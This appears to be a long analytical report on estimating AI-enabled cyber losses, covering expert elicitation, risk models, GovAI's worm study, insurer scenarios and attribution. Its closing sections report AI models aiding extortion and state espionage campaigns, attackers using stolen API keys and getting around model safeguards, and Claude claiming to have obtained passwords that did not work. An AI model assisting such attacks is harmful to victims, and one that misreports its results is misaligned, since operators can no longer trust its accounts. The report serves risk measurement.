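No experiment has measured how an AI model's ability to solve Cybench puzzles affects the number of ransomware gangs, so the team used expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for numerical estimates and how uncertain they are about them. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

The experts considered ten factors, such as the number of gangs and the chance of gaining administrator rights. For each factor, they imagined five AI models of increasing ability, for a total of 50 cases. In each case, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two limits. They discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), then gave a second set of estimates.

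The discussion showed that much depends on things other than hacking skill. Some experts doubted that AI would create many new gangs, because a criminal group has to trust its affiliates. LockBit, for example, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that new gangs could operate without a partner by reusing old ransomware code, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Experts also disagreed about ransoms. AI might find more damaging data to threaten a company with, but whether the company pays depends largely on its policies and how much money it has.

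To save time, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. The table has four such steps, and leaving out any one of them makes little difference. But if AI made all four certain to succeed, the overall success rate would rise by 71%, and the risk model would show none of that increase.

Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability. The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. For some of the nine, the width of their ranges had almost no relationship to how far their answers were from the group's average, though one would expect wider ranges for answers further from it.

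### From estimates to a distribution

The team could simply multiply the best guesses, but the result would usually be too low. The most likely number of gangs is 10, with a range of 1 to 40, so there is much more room for error above 10 than below it. For quantities like this, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If we treat 1 and 40 as the limits, the average is 13.5 gangs, though the team's fitted limits are somewhat wider. The same calculation gives an average of about 229 attempts per gang, so we expect about 3,100 attempts a year, compared with 2,000 from multiplying the most likely values.

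The team then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, the same kind of repeated random drawing that companies use with FAIR, to show how likely different totals are. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, so an expert who expects AI to help with everything produces some very high totals.

A Bayesian network represents how the quantities depend on each other. It is a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the ones it affects, and probabilities for each connection. Here, arrows run from the two test results to the factors, and from the factors to the total loss. Entering a better test result changes the estimates for all the connected factors and the estimated loss.

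The simulation can make the answer look more certain than it is. If every step before payment were at the bottom of its range, about 0.1% of attempts would succeed, and if every step were at the top, about 43% would. The simulated range is much narrower because random draws rarely put all nine steps at the same end. The narrower range is reasonable if the errors are unrelated, but if the experts have misjudged how well small companies defend themselves, most of the steps will be wrong in the same direction.

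The distribution describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss. It doesn't show how much losses would vary from year to year, so it can't give the probability of an unusually bad year.

### Language models in place of experts

Repeating this process for all nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates, and one round of elicitation takes weeks or months. So Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five characters, including a malware analyst and a network defense specialist, and asked it much the same questions. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

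Both the human and the simulated experts worked on the small-company scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities, such as the chance of getting into a network, were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of a ransom, were up to 70% lower.

These differences multiply. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower, or about one eleventh as large. In some cases, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total losses differed by more than a factor of ten.

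Part of the gap may come from the instructions. The simulated network defense specialist is told to make "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", and another expert is described as "risk-averse" and emphasizes how well security controls work. The simulated experts were also inconsistent. They sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said it could solve all the easier tasks too.

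The humans' estimates may have been too high, since nobody knows the true answer. But if simulated experts generally estimate quantities lower than humans do, the dollar totals for the other eight scenarios could be several times too small.

### Seven increases and two decreases

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with late-2025 AI than without AI. The largest relative increase was for invoice fraud by amateurs, because the simulated experts rated AI as already good at researching victims and writing personalized emails.

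Losses fell in the espionage scenario and in the one for ransomware against large companies. The formula for the average can produce this result even if the experts expect AI to help attackers. Suppose the estimate without AI is 10 gangs, with a range of 1 to 40, which gives an average of 13.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI will raise the number slightly answers 11, with a range of 8 to 15, which gives an average of about 11.2. The best guess rises by 10%, but the average falls by 17% because the new range is narrower.

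Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way. The same error could make the estimated increase too small in the other seven scenarios, so the estimates are better evidence that losses rise than of how much they rise.

The two ransomware scenarios also allow a rough test of whether AI leads criminals to attack richer victims. The number of gangs attacking small companies went up with AI, but the number attacking large companies hardly changed. If that is right, AI would mostly add losses of the size small companies already suffer.

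### Dividing the increase among the factors

People trying to prevent attacks want to know whether AI adds damage mainly through more attackers, more attempts, a higher success rate or larger losses. In the invented example of 100 ransomware gangs, however, $38 million of the $178 million increase couldn't be assigned to any single factor.

Murray and colleagues divide the increase using Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result fairly. One changes the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each change adds. They apply this to the logarithm of the loss. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a factor contributes the same amount in every order, and its share is simply

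share = log(value with AI / value without AI) / log(total loss with AI / total loss without AI)

as long as all the factors go up. The invented example then gives the following result.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Natural logarithm of ratio | Share of increase | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.20 | 0.182 | 29% | $51 million |
| Attempts per attacker | 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.223 | 35% | $62 million |
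| Probability of success | 5% | 6% | 1.20 | 0.182 | 29% | $51 million |
| Loss per success | $2 million | $2.1 million | 1.05 | 0.049 | 8% | $14 million |
| Total yearly loss | $200 million | $378 million | 1.89 | 0.637 | 100% | $178 million |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Calculating the Shapley values directly in dollars gives almost the same division here.

The shares don't show how large the increase in losses is. Suppose AI raises the number of attackers by 10% and lowers their success rate by 9%. The total loss hardly changes, but the team's method divides each change by the sum of their absolute values, so the number of attackers has a share of 50% and the success rate has a share of −50%.

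No single factor was the main cause of the increase in all nine scenarios. The number of attempts was never the largest factor, because the simulated experts thought gangs would avoid making many more attempts for fear of getting caught, and would lack the servers and other infrastructure to make them. AI agents have probably weakened this result more than any other, since an agent can run many attempts at once without anybody at the keyboard.

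### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the success rates of an attack's steps gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds only if each rate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an attack has two steps, and half of all companies have weak security, where each step succeeds 90% of the time. The other half have strong security, where each step succeeds 10% of the time. Each step succeeds 50% of the time on average, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. But both steps succeed in 41% of attacks, because most attackers who complete the first step are inside companies with weak security, where the second step is also likely to succeed.

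Murray and colleagues try to avoid this error by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did. In the example, the right answer for the second step is 82%, which gives a total of 50% × 82% = 41%. An expert who pictures an average company would say 50%, which would make the total too low. The question is harder to answer when an attacker has to repeat a step, such as spreading from one machine to the next, because the expert has to give one probability for all the repetitions.

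Each step can also only succeed or fail, with no partial success. A real gang might encrypt only half of a company's files, or break in so clumsily that the company notices two days later.

### Defenders and the supply of victims

The risk models keep defenses fixed while AI improves. If losses doubled, companies would patch their software faster, insurers would demand better security, and the police would probably put more effort into arresting gangs. Leaving out these responses makes the estimates too high, at least over several years. The omission matters less in the first months after a new AI model is released, when attackers may already be using it and small companies haven't yet changed their defenses.

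The estimate also sets no limit on the number of profitable victims. This is harmless when ten gangs make 2,000 attempts a year, since there are tens of millions of small companies and many are slow to fix their software. But suppose AI agents raised the number of attempts to 2 million, and only 100,000 companies had both a usable flaw and enough money to pay. A success rate of 6.4% would give 128,000 victims, which is more than the number of profitable targets. The real success rate would fall as the easy targets ran out or repaired their systems.

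More lucrative attacks can push the number in the other direction, because more people will want to carry them out and existing gangs will put more effort into each one. The experts can allow for this when they estimate the number of gangs, but the formula doesn't connect that number to the size of the ransoms.

Multiplication fails for attacks that nobody carries out today, which may be the ones where AI matters most. If an attack has no attackers without AI, any percentage increase still gives zero, so someone has to guess the new number directly.

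The team also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply losses by the probability that an attacker gets around the AI's safeguards. Only the losses AI adds would have to be multiplied, because the gangs would still make their original 2,000 attempts without it.

### Tests that leave out deception

Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether an AI can deceive people, but two of the nine scenarios begin with phishing, and one of those two had the largest relative increase. The simulated experts justified that increase by what they knew about AI and email, which has little to do with finding flaws in software.

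In the workshop, the human experts disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. Several felt they couldn't infer this from the tests. Some thought the two skills used to improve together, when AI companies mainly trained models on large amounts of text. They thought this happens less now that training concentrates on technical problems.

### Scores from late 2025

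When the team ran its simulations in October 2025, the best results it used were 55% on Cybench, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, from o3. The team called this level "state of the art" and compared it with a hypothetical "saturated" level, at which an AI could solve even the hardest tasks the team had selected from both tests. The "state of the art" level was probably too low even then, because the BountyBench leaderboard had no results for newer models.

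Results on simulated networks show that the AI models of 2026 are far more capable, so the saturated level probably describes today's leading models better than the late-2025 level does. Expected losses were higher at the saturated level, and the human experts' estimates had a longer tail of very large totals.

The estimate stops rising once an AI solves the hardest task. Suppose one AI model can only just solve all the selected tasks, and another can also take over a company's whole network without help. The risk model would give the same yearly loss for both. To tell them apart, the team would need harder tests and new expert estimates to go with them.

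### Would one question do as well?

An alternative is to tell the experts everything a new AI model can do and ask how much damage it would add in a year. They could consider how defenders would react, how many victims are left and what governments might do. They could also use more information about the model than its results on two tests.

Asking experts directly for the yearly loss can also reveal disagreements that questions about each step miss. If experts agree about every step of an attack but disagree about the yearly loss, they must disagree about how the steps combine or about something the formula leaves out. Multiplying their answers about the steps would produce a total that looks like a consensus, although many of them might reject it.

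SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to think about, and that older studies of elicitation found better results when people broke a problem into parts. Two experts answering a broad question may have quite different attacks in mind without realizing it. The detailed version also shows where the damage comes from, so a company can see which step to make harder. But the researchers accept that combining the answers could cancel the gain from asking better questions. They would like to use both methods and compare the results.

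That comparison seems well worth making. Asking experts directly helps most where the risk models are weakest, such as on how defenders react. But an expert who answers "$20 billion" gives others very little to check, whereas anyone can look at the estimate of ten gangs and argue that it should be 20.

### Berkeley's phishing network

Some of these problems come from SaferAI's design. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, the review by Berkeley researchers, sketches a Bayesian network for phishing that includes defenders from the start. One part of the network covers attackers, including how well the AI writes, and another covers defenses such as email filters. The network estimates the probability that an employee opens a malicious email.

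A phishing study cited in the review shows how much the defensive part could matter. Heiding and colleagues found that 54% of people clicked on a link in emails that an AI had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. They also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. Without a filter, 1,000 AI emails would get 540 clicks, and 1,000 ordinary phishing emails would get 120. A filter that caught 97.25% of the AI emails would reduce their clicks to about 15. Few companies would match that detection rate in practice, and attackers would adapt to the filter, but a network with no place for defenses can't represent the difference.

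The Berkeley researchers also propose a way to update expert estimates with new data, by treating each estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert expects 30% of people to click, and the researchers give this estimate the weight of 20 observations, equivalent to 6 clicks out of 20. If a trial then finds 54 clicks out of 100, the combined total is 60 out of 120, so the new estimate is 50%. The expert's original estimate matters less as more trial results come in.

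So far the network is only an illustration, without the data to fill it in. It also has no dollar amounts, because it ends when the employee opens the email.

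## How can the chance of a billion-dollar attack be estimated?

To estimate the chance of an attack that costs more than $1 billion, we need to know how many attacks happen and how often one becomes that large. The average yearly losses that SaferAI's models estimate are not enough, because they can rise without changing this chance. For example, AI could double the world's cybercrime losses through small frauds alone.

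### Number of attacks times the chance of a huge loss

If attacks are independent of each other, the formula is

chance of at least one = 1 − exp(−number of successful attacks × chance that each exceeds the amount)

Multiplying the number of attacks by the chance that each causes damage above the amount gives the expected number of such attacks. The chance that none happens is exp(−expected number), and subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one.

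Suppose there are 1,000 successful attacks on companies a year, and each has a 1-in-20,000 chance of costing more than $1 billion. We would expect 0.05 such attacks a year, or one every 20 years on average, and the chance of at least one in a given year is 4.9%. If AI increases the number of successful attacks by 50% and nothing else changes, that chance rises to 7.2%.

But the chance depends heavily on which companies the extra attacks hit. If all 500 victims are small companies with little to lose, the chance stays at 4.9%. Now suppose AI lets attackers into only 10 more companies, all of them very large manufacturers, where 1 attack in 200 costs more than $1 billion. That adds another 0.05 to the expected number of billion-dollar attacks, and the yearly chance rises to 9.5%.

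### Heavy tails

Measuring a 1-in-20,000 chance directly would require records of far more than 20,000 attacks, so analysts have to extrapolate from smaller losses. Cyber losses are heavy-tailed, which means the chance of a loss exceeding a given amount falls slowly as that amount grows, and a few huge events can make up much of the total.

A power law is a simple way to describe such a tail. The chance of exceeding an amount is then proportional to that amount raised to the power −α, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Suppose 1 in 1,000 attacks costs more than $50 million. A $1 billion loss is 20 times as large, so the chance that an attack exceeds it is 0.001 divided by 20^α.

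| α | Chance that an attack exceeds $1 billion | Yearly chance of at least one, with 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 8,100 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 1 in 20,000 | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 89,000 | 1.1% |

It would be hard to tell these three values of α apart with only a handful of losses above $50 million. Yet the choice between them changes the estimated chance of a billion-dollar attack by a factor of ten, while 50% more attacks would raise it by less than a factor of 1.5. The extrapolation also assumes that billion-dollar attacks are larger versions of $50 million ones, but they may work quite differently.

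### When many victims share one flaw

The formula assumes that a loss at one company doesn't change the chance of a loss at another. Suppose each of 2,000 companies has a 5% chance of losing $1 million to an attack this year. We expect 100 victims and $100 million in losses. Under this assumption, the number of victims will almost always be between 70 and 130, and losses have practically no chance of reaching $1 billion.

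Now suppose all 2,000 companies run the same accounting software, and their only danger is an attacker finding a flaw in it and hitting them all at once, which happens once every 20 years on average. Each company still has a 5% chance of losing $1 million each year, and the average yearly loss is still $100 million. But the companies now have a 5% chance each year of losing $2 billion together (whether the law would treat that as a single incident is a separate question).

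The formula still works if we count outbreaks instead of victims. The trouble is that there have been very few large outbreaks to count.

### Two worms from one leak

In July 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). The paper estimates the risk from worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. It covers only worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on large numbers of machines.

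Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers released many worms that spread widely, though most didn't destroy data. Microsoft and others then improved their security, and major worms became rare. The dataset that the study uses has only two since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost roughly $1–4 billion and NotPetya around $10 billion. Two such attacks between 2009 and 2025 imply a chance of about 13% a year.

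Both worms used attack code that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed for spying. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017. North Korea released WannaCry within a month, and Russia released NotPetya six weeks after that. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for code like this, which works against software on more than 10 million systems, needs no action by the victim, and lets the attacker run commands remotely with an administrator's powers or higher. They argue that writing an elite exploit is the main obstacle to building a destructive worm. The NSA reportedly took nearly a year to write one, and exploit brokers pay $1–7 million for comparable code.

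Getting an elite exploit can't be the only obstacle. After the NSA's code leaked, anybody could use it, and some of the many individual hackers in the world would presumably have liked to. But states released both of the destructive worms that followed, and even North Korea's was full of mistakes. Halstead and Righetti accept that the rest of the work takes skill, though they expect an AI that can write elite exploits to be good at that too.

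The cost of an outbreak can depend heavily on luck. One of North Korea's mistakes in WannaCry was including a kill switch, which a security researcher triggered by accident after about seven hours. By then the worm had infected some 230,000 computers, and the number had been doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. At that pace, six more hours would have brought it to 8 million computers and $66 billion in damage. With 13 more hours instead of six, it would have reached every vulnerable computer and caused $3.9 trillion in damage.

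Halstead and Righetti reject the largest of these figures because companies would have disconnected their machines, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers are infected. They think worst-case versions of the two worms could have done about $100 billion of damage in 2017, and use $150 billion as a rough upper bound for a worm today.

### Willing and able

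The study estimates the chance of a major worm from the chance that an attacker is willing to release one and the chance that the attacker is able to. It uses the same five-level RAND scale as SaferAI. The table gives the median estimates from Halstead and Righetti themselves, from cybersecurity experts, and from superforecasters, in that order.

| Attackers | Estimated number | At least one is willing | Can write an elite exploit | Can build the rest of the worm |
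|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | About 1 million | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
| Individual professionals | 10,000–100,000 | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| Teams of about ten | 100–1,000 | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
| States such as North Korea | 10–50 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
| Leading states | About 5 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

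All these estimates are for one year, without further progress in AI. Multiplying across a row gives the chance that this class of attacker releases a worm. For leading states, the researchers' own figures give 3% × 95% × 100%, or about 2.9%. The chance that at least one class does so is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

where each p is the chance for one class. Adding the five chances would count a year with two attacks twice.

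Putting the medians into this formula gives about 4% for the researchers, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. These are rough versions of the study's results, which come from a simulation over the full range of each estimate. The historical rate of 13% lies between the researchers' figure and the superforecasters'. Most of the gap between the groups comes from how willing they think states are to release a worm. All three agree that leading states could build one, but the experts put the chance that one would want to release it in a given year at 35%, and the researchers put it at 3%. Better tests of AI models can't settle this disagreement because it is about what states want.

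The study calculates the expected loss by multiplying the chance of a major worm by the damage it would do, using a range of $1–150 billion. It counts only the first major worm in a year because that attack could prompt companies to improve their security or other attackers to copy it, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

### The same worms with better AI

Halstead and Righetti then ask how the risk would change if AI removed the main obstacle. In their scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers can write elite exploits after three months of full-time work with AI. Anyone can download the model, and it has no safeguards. The baseline is a world in which AI stops improving, so both worlds include the models that existed when people answered the questions.

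Under these assumptions, the risk model gives $1–10 billion a year in gross added damage from the first major worm, with very wide uncertainty.

The study also asked people to estimate the overall risk directly. SaferAI's researchers would like to compare such estimates with the results of their own models.

| Question about 2026 | Group | AI stops improving | AI can write elite exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
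| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The 12% and 5% are calculated from the study's statement that the chance rose by factors of 3.5 and 3. By the experts' estimates, AI adds about 29 percentage points to the chance of a $10 billion worm and $52 billion a year to expected damage. By the superforecasters' estimates, it adds 10 points and $23 billion a year. Both dollar amounts are several times as large as the risk model's.

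Halstead and Righetti don't believe the baseline damage figures, which average $10–15 billion a year, around ten times what the historical record implies. Smaller worms are unlikely to account for the difference, because worms spread exponentially and the largest ones should do most of the damage.

A tiny probability of an enormous loss may explain part of it. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. If such a disaster cost $5 trillion, that 0.1% chance would add $5 billion to the expected loss, half of the superforecasters' total. People are not good at telling a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, and here the difference changes the expected loss by $4.5 billion a year.

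The factor by which AI raises the risk is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, because someone who overestimates the damage both with and without AI can still get the ratio right. This factor is between about 3 and 5 across the direct questions.

### A small survey, already overtaken

GovAI invited 33 people to the survey. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the direct questions in the summer of 2025. Only four experts responded to the second round that winter, and the experts' estimates of willingness and ability come from those four. The median of four answers is the midpoint of the middle two, so one changed answer could move it a long way. The researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had also commented on drafts of the study. Unlike SaferAI's experts, the participants couldn't discuss their answers with each other.

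Halstead and Righetti describe their results as order-of-magnitude guides. They also question the model's design, which treats all attackers in a class as equally able. That is reasonable for five leading states but not for tens of thousands of individual hackers. If a quarter of 10,000 hackers can write an elite exploit, 2,500 people can attack with one. That is much more dangerous than a 25% chance that all 10,000 can write one and a 75% chance that nobody can. They say a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better. Without one, the model may underestimate how much damage AI adds.

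The study also excludes worms that rewrite their own code as they spread. AI might make these possible sooner, and they may not need an elite exploit.

AI has also approached the capability in the scenario much faster than forecasters expected. The median expert thought AI would reach it in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster around 2030. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws and written code to exploit some of them. None of the published examples had all the features of an elite exploit. One came close, but its target, the operating system FreeBSD, runs on too few machines to qualify. Halstead and Righetti now think a model at the level of Mythos might meet their definition if it were released without safeguards for anyone to download.

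Anthropic didn't release Mythos without restrictions. The median respondent in each group thought that safeguards, or a four-month head start for defenders, would lower the risk compared with an unrestricted release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Patches help only once people install them, so the researchers expect AI like Mythos to raise the risk for the first few weeks or months after release. They are unsure about its effect after that.

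### A week without power for 100 million people

The worst worm in the study would cost about ten times as much as NotPetya. A disastrous attack on the power grid would exceed past grid attacks by a much larger factor. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a $100 billion attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

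If we measure disruption as people multiplied by time, the imagined blackout comes to 700 million person-days. One ten-thousandth of that is 70,000 person-days, or 280,000 people losing power for six hours. No statistical method can derive a credible probability of the large blackout from outages of that size.

The report therefore looks at what attackers would need to either damage essential equipment or cause a blackout that spreads and lasts. Unlike with worms, it finds no single technical obstacle that AI could remove. The attackers would need many different skills and would have to coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Starting a blackout may be the easier part. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's in which taking down 10% of the targeted generators was enough to cause a widespread blackout.

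Leading states may already be able to carry out the $100 billion attack, but fear of retaliation seems to deter them outside wartime, so it is unclear whether making the attack easier for them would raise the risk much. An AI that let less skilled attackers do it would probably create more serious dangers elsewhere first. GovAI concludes that $100 billion is a poor trigger for expensive precautions against grid attacks. It considers $10 billion attacks "qualitatively easier" and thinks they may be a more useful threshold.

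### Insurers' disaster scenarios

Insurers have to prepare for disasters that have never happened, so they write detailed scenarios and calculate the cost of each. The cost may be enough to check whether an insurer could pay all the claims. A rule about risk also requires a probability, and not every scenario comes with one.

In 2019, Lloyd's described a hypothetical worm that arrives by email and encrypts the files of hundreds of thousands of companies. Halstead and Righetti report that the three versions of this scenario would cost $85 billion, $159 billion and $193 billion. Lloyd's called them unlikely but plausible, which could mean a chance of 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000.

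A later scenario does include probabilities. Lloyd's (2023) worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model an attack on a major payments system at three levels of severity.

| Scenario | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 2019 (three versions) | $85–193 billion | None given |
| Payments attack, "major" | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% (1 in 30 years) |
| Payments attack, "severe" | Roughly $9 trillion (implied by the other figures) | 0.50% (1 in 200 years) |
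| Payments attack, "extreme" | $16 trillion | 0.12% (1 in 1,000 years) |

Lloyd's multiplies each cost by its probability and adds the results, which gives an expected loss of about $140 billion. The costs are reductions in the world's economic output over five years, so they include far more than property damage.

It isn't clear what period the probabilities cover. Lloyd's says they apply to "the next five years", but a 1-in-30-year event normally has a 3.3% chance of happening in any single year, or about 16% over five years. If 3.32% is the chance over all five years, the attack is closer to a 1-in-150-year event, and the expected loss is $28 billion a year instead of $140 billion.

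Even the lower reading seems high. It implies a yearly chance of about 0.8% that an attack on payments costs more than $2 trillion, eight times the chance superforecasters gave of worms doing more than $1 trillion of damage. The costliest worm on record did around $10 billion. In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's explains that payment companies mostly run their own software and share few weak points, so an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to spread through the whole system. It also acknowledges that there are few precedents and that the probability is hard to model. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* quotes Lloyd's as saying such attacks "have never been seen".

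These scenarios are useful for thinking about how losses spread from one company to another, but they can't show how much risk an AI model adds, because neither compares a world with the model to one without it.

### What two attacks can support

The 13% yearly chance of a billion-dollar worm is based on only two actual events in 16 years. If such worms arrive independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly chance is about 1.5% to 36%. That is narrow enough to rule out a worm like this every year, but too wide to distinguish a 5% chance from a 25% chance.

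The true uncertainty is larger because the two worms relied on the same leak, so they weren't independent. It may be more accurate to count one leak in 16 years that led to billion-dollar damage. That gives a rate of about 6% a year, with an interval from 0.2% to 29%. WannaCry may not belong on the list, since $1 billion is the bottom of its estimated range. The rate has probably also changed since 2017, because Windows is now harder to attack and attackers have much better tools.

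Attacks other than worms can also cause $1 billion in losses. The theft from Bybit cost $1.5 billion, and the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost more than that if lost income counts. Adding these two cases, both from 2025, doubles the number of events. The chance of a billion-dollar attack of any kind is therefore higher than that of a billion-dollar worm, perhaps much higher.

NotPetya is the only worm on record that caused losses of $10 billion or more. One event gives the same interval of 0.2% to 29%, which contains both groups' estimates without further AI progress and the superforecasters' 15% with it. We therefore can't use history to tell which of the two scenarios we have been living in, let alone to check the estimated difference between them.

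Collecting enough data to detect AI's effect would take a long time. Suppose AI doubles the rate of billion-dollar worms, from one every eight years to one every four. The chance of seeing none in the next four years would fall from 61% to 37%. Either four years without such a worm or a single new one would therefore be only weak evidence about whether AI had made a difference.

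## How much of the loss from a known attack can be assigned to an AI model?

There have been too few billion-dollar attacks to show AI's effect statistically, but investigators can examine a single attack in detail. To assign part of its loss to an AI model, they need to know who attacked, whether the attacker used AI, which model it was, and what would have happened without it. Police and security firms mostly work on identifying the attacker. Even if they are certain it was North Korea, for example, they can't infer from that how much of the loss AI caused.

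### Who holds the evidence

| Question | Useful evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked? | Servers, malware, the trail of stolen money | The victim, security firms, police, intelligence agencies |
| Did the attacker use AI? | Conversations with a model, instructions to a model in the attacker's files, unusually fast activity | The attacker and the model's developer, sometimes the victim |
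| Which model? | Account records and logs of requests | The developer, or a company that resells access |
| What would have happened without it? | The attacker's earlier record, similar attacks without AI, tests of other models | Nobody has the answer, so someone has to estimate it |

A victim can often recover the commands that ran on its computers, but a command looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. If the commands ran at several a second for hours, no person typed them, but ordinary hacking software could have sent them instead of a model.

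AI can also make the attacker harder to identify. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's Claude models, the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. One person with AI can now run a campaign that until recently would have taken a skilled team.

The developer's logs are usually the best evidence of which model an attacker used, but they can identify the wrong person. Software connects to a model with an API key, a kind of password that also determines who pays. Anthropic describes a hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. Another group sold what it said was cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. A criminal who bought that access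 could sincerely but wrongly tell the police they had used Claude.

The attacker's software isn't enough to identify the model either. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, participants used Anthropic's Claude Code to run a Chinese model.

If attackers download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer has no logs of their requests. Police might find the model and the conversations if they seize the computers, but they can rarely do that when the attackers are state hackers in another country. A lack of logs is therefore very weak evidence that an attacker didn't use AI.

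### Seventeen victims and their ransom demands

In 2025, a criminal used Claude Code in a data theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. Anthropic (2025) found that Claude had helped break into networks, choose which data to steal and calculate ransoms from the victims' financial records. The criminal threatened to publish the data. The Japan Times (2025) reported ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000, while Anthropic reported that some exceeded $500,000.

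If all 17 organizations had paid a ransom in that range, the total would have been between about $1.3 million and $8.5 million. But Anthropic's announcement reports no payments, so the ransom losses could have been zero. The total damage could still exceed the ransom demands, because a victim's other costs are often larger than the ransom.

Anthropic thinks attacks like these would otherwise have needed a team of people. So this criminal probably couldn't have attacked all 17 organizations alone, but we don't know how many attacks they could have carried out without Claude. If each victim lost $1 million and the criminal would have managed four attacks without Claude, then Claude added $13 million of the $17 million loss. If the criminal would have managed ten, Claude added $7 million. We can't tell from the logs which estimate is closer, because they contain only what the criminal did with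 Claude.

### When AI does 80–90% of the work

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded against a few of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps.

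PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security critics were skeptical of the 80-90% figure. Even if the figure is right, it measures the AI's share of the effort, not its share of the loss. Some of that effort was useless, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

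The percentage also depends on what one counts. In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The person therefore contributed about 1% to 14% of the time. But the group's procedure required that approval, so the attack depended on it as much as on Claude's work.

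Anthropic gives no dollar figure for the damage. Suppose the group broke into four organizations and each lost $25 million, for a total of $100 million. AI added nothing if the group had enough skilled staff to break into all four without it, and $75 million if the group had staff for only one. Assigning AI 85% of the damage because it did 85% of the work would give $85 million, which is wrong in both cases. AI might also have freed the group's staff to attack somebody else, and that damage wouldn't appear in an investigation of these four victims.

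The company's 2026 report also calls autonomy and harm "separate axes". In several of the most serious break-ins it describes, a person directed every step.

### One AI tool in a $6.3 billion theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. The attackers had spent months getting in. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's internal AI tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets. From there they got into a service that authorizes withdrawals.

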